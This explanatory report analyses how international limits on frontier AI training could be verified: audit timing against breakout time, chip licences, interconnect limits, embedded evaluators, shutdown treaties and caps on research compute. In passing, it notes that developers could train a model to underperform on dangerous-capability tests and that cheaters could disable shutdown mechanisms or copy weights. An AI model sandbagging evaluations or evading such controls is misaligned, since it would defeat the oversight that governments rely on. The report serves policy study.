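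A cap on AI training can be shallow or deep, depending on how much it requires a developer to change its plans. The largest known run in mid-2026 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer that planned no larger run could easily keep a promise to stay below 10^27 FLOP for a year, but its compliance would be poor evidence that it would keep to a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

The arms-control cases give some support to both sides. Russia and the United States stayed within New START's caps for three years after Russia suspended its participation, as Chayes and Chayes might have predicted. But perhaps neither country wanted many more warheads during those years. The INF Treaty went much further, requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy weapons they had only recently deployed. They complied, but under unusually strict inspections and at a time when Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut Soviet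 military spending.

The overall compliance rate can also be a poor guide to danger. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties. If the Soviet Union had been the only one ever to cheat, the compliance rate would be above 99 per cent, but a superpower would still have had tons of anthrax. An agreement on AI would similarly depend on a handful of countries and companies.

### How far AI resembles these weapons

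*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by Chinese and Western researchers, examines how the two leading AI powers might check each other. It draws on past cooperation, considers how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims", and discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure.

Arms control treaties are easier to verify when they limit something inspectors can count. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so an inspector who found a tank of bacteria would also have to work out what it was for. Similarly, a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would be easier to verify than a ban on "dangerous AI".

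Like battleships, large AI data centres are visible to some extent, but the same data centre can serve customers, train a new model and run computations for an intelligence agency. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, study how such mixed uses affect arms control. A missile silo has one purpose and a fixed location, whereas a biological fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and sits in a factory full of commercial secrets. Daley places AI computing between the two, though not neatly.

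An inspector checking the size of a training run might learn how quickly a country can expand its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. The inspector's government could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. Daley expects a vicious circle in which a country restricts access to protect its secrets, the other side becomes uncertain and demands more access, and that demand makes the first country more afraid of spying.

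Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think governments wouldn't have to wait for new technology if they gave auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies. That is technically simpler, but it resembles the "anytime anywhere" inspections that the United States proposed and then decided it couldn't accept. Lawfare instead describes computing on private data and revealing only the result, much as the American equipment at the Soviet missile plant was meant to do. Daley considers such methods unproven against a hostile state.

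AI development also moves much faster than battleship construction. *Yamato* took four years to build, while a training run of 10^26 FLOP can take three weeks. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries will pay for enough monitoring to sustain a pause only while the weaker country would need at least 6.89 months of secret development to catch up with the leader. As computing power grows, the catch-up time falls to that threshold after 18.9 months, and the pause ends. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and growth rates, but they suggest that the terms of a five-year pause would have to be revised before it ended.

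Destroying an AI model is also harder to verify than destroying a missile. Inspectors could watch workers crush or burn a missile and know that it was gone, but a deleted model may survive as a copy.

The largest difference may be what each side hopes to win. Many nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting that neither could safely destroy the other. Daley argues that if AI could give one country a lasting and decisive lead, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring that warned its rival. The country behind may also refuse a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and suggests that the United States threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. Japan accepted second place in the Washington Naval Treaty but later left, partly because it resented the unequal ratio.

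*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. These steps require much less of either side than a cap on training would. Daley thinks two countries that expect to keep developing AI could also agree to declare large training runs in advance. Neither would have to slow down, but each would be less likely to face a surprise like the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961.

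Shih and colleagues say that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, and discuss how to develop them in ways that both countries trust. In the nuclear case, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect explosions before governments put them into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley thinks that would be too slow for AI and suggests short rounds of testing, which each country could begin separately before any treaty talks.

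## Turning a promise into something that can be checked

An auditor can't check today whether a developer will stay below 10^26 FLOP next year, but it can check each week of that year once the week is over. Fifty-two weekly audits cover the whole year, and each relies only on recent chip logs and power readings.

The developer can still break its promise, or refuse the next audit and leave the agreement, but audits shorten the time during which others have to take its word. A rival that paused in return for an unaudited one-year promise could lose a year before finding out that the developer had cheated. With weekly audits, it might lose two or three weeks. The parties should also agree in advance that a missed audit at least frees the others to resume training, even if it doesn't count as proof of cheating.

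In the worst case, the developer starts cheating just after an audit, so the auditor doesn't see the evidence for a full interval. Someone then has to analyse it, and someone has to act on it. Rolling audits can stop a breach in time only if

audit interval + time to analyse + time to respond < breakout time.

The parties can meet this condition by auditing faster or by making the forbidden activity take longer. The Iran nuclear deal did both, and its limits on enrichment lengthened Iran's breakout time to about a year.

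### How nuclear inspectors set the clock

The IAEA has long planned its inspections around a similar comparison. Its 2001 glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It also estimates how long a country would need to turn different materials into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built the workshops and tested everything else. The agency's timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should detect that a significant quantity is missing.

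| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure chemical compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA may relax these goals for a country once it concludes that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. According to its 2022 glossary, the agency now also tailors inspections to each country by working out the plausible routes to a bomb and the time available to detect each step. An AI inspectorate could similarly visit a company with a million chips more often than one with 10,000.

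Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, found the first row of the table puzzling. The estimate of 7 to 10 days seemed reasonable, because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945. But a monthly inspection could come three weeks after a country had finished its bomb parts. Cochran also thought even a month was far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, since the agency's staff couldn't write their report and get it through the board to the UN Security Council in that time. In practice, tight budgets and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

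The IAEA's goals cover only detection. The agency aims to deter cheats, who may decide against trying if they expect to be discovered within a month. But an AI agreement meant to stop a forbidden run before it finishes has to detect the run early enough to leave time for a response.

### Four weeks or three days

An H100-class chip can do about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them do 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. At Grok 4's higher estimated efficiency, the same run takes about three weeks. A million chips would need only about three days, if the developer could keep them equally busy.

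A developer that started either run the day after a quarterly audit would finish long before the next audit. Surprise visits would help a little. If auditors came at random times, four times a year on average, they would have a 27 per cent chance of arriving during the 29-day run, but only a 3 per cent chance during the three-day run.

The next table shows how much time different schedules would leave for a response, in the worst case.

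| Audit interval | Time to analyse | Time left with 100,000 chips | Time left with 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 days | None | None |
| 2 weeks | 3 days | 12 days | None |
| 1 week | 3 days | 19 days | None |
| 1 day | 1 day | 27 days | 21 hours |

With 100,000 chips, even the two-week interval Dean and Larsen suggest for compute disclosures leaves some time to act. With a million chips, only something close to continuous monitoring works, such as the electrical current sensor that detected hidden training within seconds in Kimpson's tests. A government would also need to decide its response beforehand, because 21 hours is too short for a negotiation.

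These figures assume the run is a violation from its first day. If the only rule is a ban on exceeding 10^26 FLOP, an auditor who finds the run on day 20 has found nothing illegal. The parties could solve this by also requiring developers to declare any run above 10^25 FLOP in advance. An undeclared run on 100,000 chips would then break the rules on its third day, with 26 days still to go. But stopping the run on day 25 might achieve little, because the developer would keep a checkpoint that could be nearly as capable as the finished model.

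### Chips with an expiring licence

Some proposed hardware would act before an auditor noticed anything. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can read all the data and instructions that go in and out and sign statements about the AI chip's work. Many guarantee processors could combine their statements to prove that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the actual number.

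The owner or an outside authority could also give the guarantee processor rules to enforce. For example, the processor could block any job above a certain size unless the developer had a current licence, or stop a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. The second rule would be easier to evade, since a developer might train its model to do badly on the test. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its signing keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

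Such a chip can help hold a developer to its promise because its permission to run expires. The guarantee processor would need a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and would block the chip if the update didn't arrive. A developer that left an agreement would therefore lose the use of its chips without anyone having to seize them. But in three months, a developer could complete three runs of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, or about 31 on a million. The update interval, which Petrie and colleagues made adjustable, has to meet the same condition as an audit interval.

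A licence could also expire after a set number of operations instead of a set time. If 100,000 chips were each licensed for 10^20 operations, they would stop after a combined total of 10^25, which would take about three days at 40 per cent utilisation. But chips doing ordinary work at the same rate would also need a new licence every three days.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. The enclosure would have to withstand tampering by a government that owns the building, and the cheap TEE.fail attack already works against existing server processors. The millions of chips already in use don't have such enclosures, so for years an agreement would have to combine licences for new chips with inspections of old ones.

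Whoever controls the updates has great power over the chips' owners. Petrie and colleagues consider arrangements ranging from control by the owner alone to control by a quorum of states. Suppose the United States and China each hold one key. If every renewal needs both keys, either government can switch off the other's data centres during an unrelated trade dispute. If blocking a chip needs both keys, a government that cheats can veto its own punishment. A government with sole control could use licences to punish a company it disliked, and hackers who stole the keys might be able to stop everyone's chips at once. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle would waste $4.8 million a day, and the customers who rely on them could lose much more.

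The design has some protections against abuse. Anyone could inspect the hardware and software. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could set it off remotely. Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules. If later updates couldn't withdraw that permission, hospitals and businesses could rely on their chips whatever happened between governments.

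### Slower connections between chips

A simpler limit restricts the connections between chips and leaves the chips themselves unchanged. Inspectors might allow chips to exchange data at full speed within groups of 256, but only slowly with anything outside their group. One group working alone would need 31 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a developer would have to make many groups work together over the slow connections.

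To do that, the groups have to keep combining their changes to the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, one set of changes is 2 terabytes. Sending it over a link that carries 1 gigabyte per second would take 33 minutes, and 100,000 such exchanges would take more than six years. Only a little text has to cross the link to answer a customer's question, so a group could keep serving customers normally.

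Engineers could weaken this limit by exchanging changes less often. If each group made 100 updates between exchanges, the 100,000 updates would need only 1,000 exchanges, which would take 23 days. The model might learn less efficiently, but developers are already getting better at spreading training across distant sites. Small experiments and much of the answer-writing in reinforcement learning also fit within a single group. Slow connections could therefore make very large runs harder but leave much AI research unaffected.

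Inspectors could try a crude version of this soon, by removing cables and switches and sealing the racks. Models too large for one group would run slowly, and so would scientific simulations that need fast links. The risk of abuse is lower than with licences, because nobody holds a key that could be used from abroad to shut down a data centre. But the operator can put the cables back, so the restriction would delay them only for as long as rewiring takes, though the broken seals may give inspectors some warning.

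### Evaluators inside the company

The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants in every frontier company may learn about a training run before it starts. If they learned about a 29-day run two weeks before it began, they would have 43 days to report a concern and get a response before the run ended.

Evaluators don't depend on new hardware, and Anthropic has already started working with them. Twenty evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, about as much as running 100,000 chips for two days. But most of the jobs that AI agents start by themselves won't come up in any meeting, so evaluators also need a complete account of how compute is used.

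*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the arrangement as permanent, but it is voluntary, and Anthropic could end it unless a law or contract prevents that. The evaluators can raise an alarm but cannot stop a run. They might leak trade secrets to a rival or a government. They might also become reluctant to criticise a company that controls their access, especially if their organisation's future depended on it. A sudden withdrawal of access would at least warn outsiders that something had changed.

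### Shutting chips down

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest starting with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. They think the US government could impose one now with little preparation. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their chips to serve customers. Companies would keep earning money from the chips, but could quickly switch them back to training. Cutting power to the chips would be easier to verify and slower to reverse, but would also end service to customers.

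The AI Futures Project, which made those suggestions, has also proposed a more drastic treaty between the United States and China, called Plan A. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would stop working without regular encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its data centres in Canada, and its chips would need the same messages from the United States. If either country cheated, the other would stop sending the messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

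Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises several doubts about this. A cheater might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, or copy its weights and algorithms elsewhere just before its data centres were destroyed. The most serious doubt is whether anyone would carry out the threat. If China discovered that the United States had cheated, it could destroy the American data centres and expect to lose its own, or join the race and keep them. Fear of retaliation helps to prevent nuclear attacks, but here it would deter the other side from punishing a cheater.

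As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then start the destruction of both countries' data centres before anyone could question it. It would be safer to automate a reversible measure, such as withholding the "continue" messages for 48 hours.

### Capping the computing used for research

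All these controls mainly target large training runs or whole data centres. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that, from January 2027, each company use at most 15 per cent of its computing for capabilities research. Auditors would check this through regular compute disclosures. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

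How long the delay would be depends first on how much research slows down when it has fewer chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66 per cent of its computing on capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15 per cent leaves 23 per cent of the original research compute. If labour stays the same, progress falls to about half its previous rate, because 0.23^0.45 is about 0.51. But AI agents now do much of the labour, and they run on the same chips. If labour fell in the same proportion, progress would fall to 23 per cent of its previous rate.

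The delay also depends on how close the intelligence explosion is. At half speed, a company takes twice as long to reach it, so the delay equals the time it would have needed at full speed. The table applies the two rates to different starting points.

| Time left without a cap | Delay if labour stays the same | Delay if labour falls with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 10 months |
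| 6 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| 1 year | 11 months | 3.4 years |

Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year is well within this range, but the range is wide, and the calculation leaves out the computing used directly for training. The time left is especially uncertain. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates from METR's study of Anthropic that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the current acceleration compounded, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

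Growth in computing would also weaken the cap, because it limits research's share of computing rather than the amount. If a company's total computing triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, 15 per cent of it will equal the old 66 per cent after about 16 months. Research would still be slower than without the cap, but the company would have as many chips for it as before. Auditors could also miss a breach. If their error is 6 percentage points, a company that reports 15 per cent could be using 21, which is 40 per cent more than the cap allows.

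If only American companies accept the cap, Chinese companies may catch up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States could slow down without falling behind because it has about nine times as much AI computing as China. If American companies used 15 per cent of their computing for capabilities research and Chinese companies used 66 per cent of theirs, the Americans would still be using about twice as much. But the American computing would be split among several competing companies, while China might pool its chips.

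What companies do with the computing they take away from research also matters. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, most of it goes to customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) instead models taking computing from customers and giving it to safety research. In the main version of the model, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying capabilities. Of the policies Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. If that is right, a cap is worth much less than a large safety budget, but the result depends on how reliably extra chips make AI safer, which is very hard to know in advance.

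A cap is only one way to slow research. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested requiring companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their computing on customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide what counts as safety research, and a company that used the safety share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals.

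Companies could also agree to use only older models for AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a compute cap about as good as this delay or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more lasting benefits. IFP, a think tank, would move computing away from automated AI research only after that research crossed a threshold of severe risk. This would restrict research less if the danger never appeared, but someone would have to decide when the threshold had been crossed, which Anthropic has found very difficult.

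### Software overhang

A pause on large training runs doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms with small experiments. Lifland calls the resulting store of unused improvements a software overhang. Once training resumes, developers could use these improvements all at once, causing a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Before then, spies could steal them, or a cheater could use them in a secret training run.

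The overhang shortens breakout time. Suppose a dangerous model takes 29 days to train when the pause begins, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. In the last column of the table, the developer also triples its number of chips every year.

| Length of pause | Better software, same chips | Better software and more chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 days | 29 days |
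| 1 year | 10 days | 3 days |
| 2 years | 3 days | 9 hours |

A weekly audit with three days of analysis would leave 19 days to respond at the start of the pause but none after a year, even if the developer had bought no new chips. A cap on research computing slows the growth of the overhang, which is one reason Lifland prefers it to a limit on training runs alone.

A pause can also come too early. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that pauses don't give people the most time at the capability levels where they need it. If a pause starts while models are fairly weak, safety researchers spend it studying weak models, and the overhang may then carry developers quickly through the dangerous levels. Instead of a pause, felipecalerof proposes several layers of adjustable limits on research computing and a tax on deploying AI above a certain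 capability.

Extra chips also create an overhang. Plan A would halt software progress from about 2030 but let the world's AI computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

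Forethought therefore leans towards the reverse: stop building chips and data centres, and let software improve slowly. This would be easier to undo, because a government could build more data centres later, while undoing Plan A would mean destroying data centres that its economy depended on. But better software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects, and Forethought accepts that making models more capable through more computing is probably safer than doing so through new algorithms.

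Inspectors can count chips but not the algorithms that a developer has written down and not yet used, so an agreement would have to lower its limits on training as if the overhang were growing. At the rate in the table, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^25 after two years. At 40 per cent utilisation, about 800 H100s could reach the lower limit within a year, and a site that small is very hard to find.
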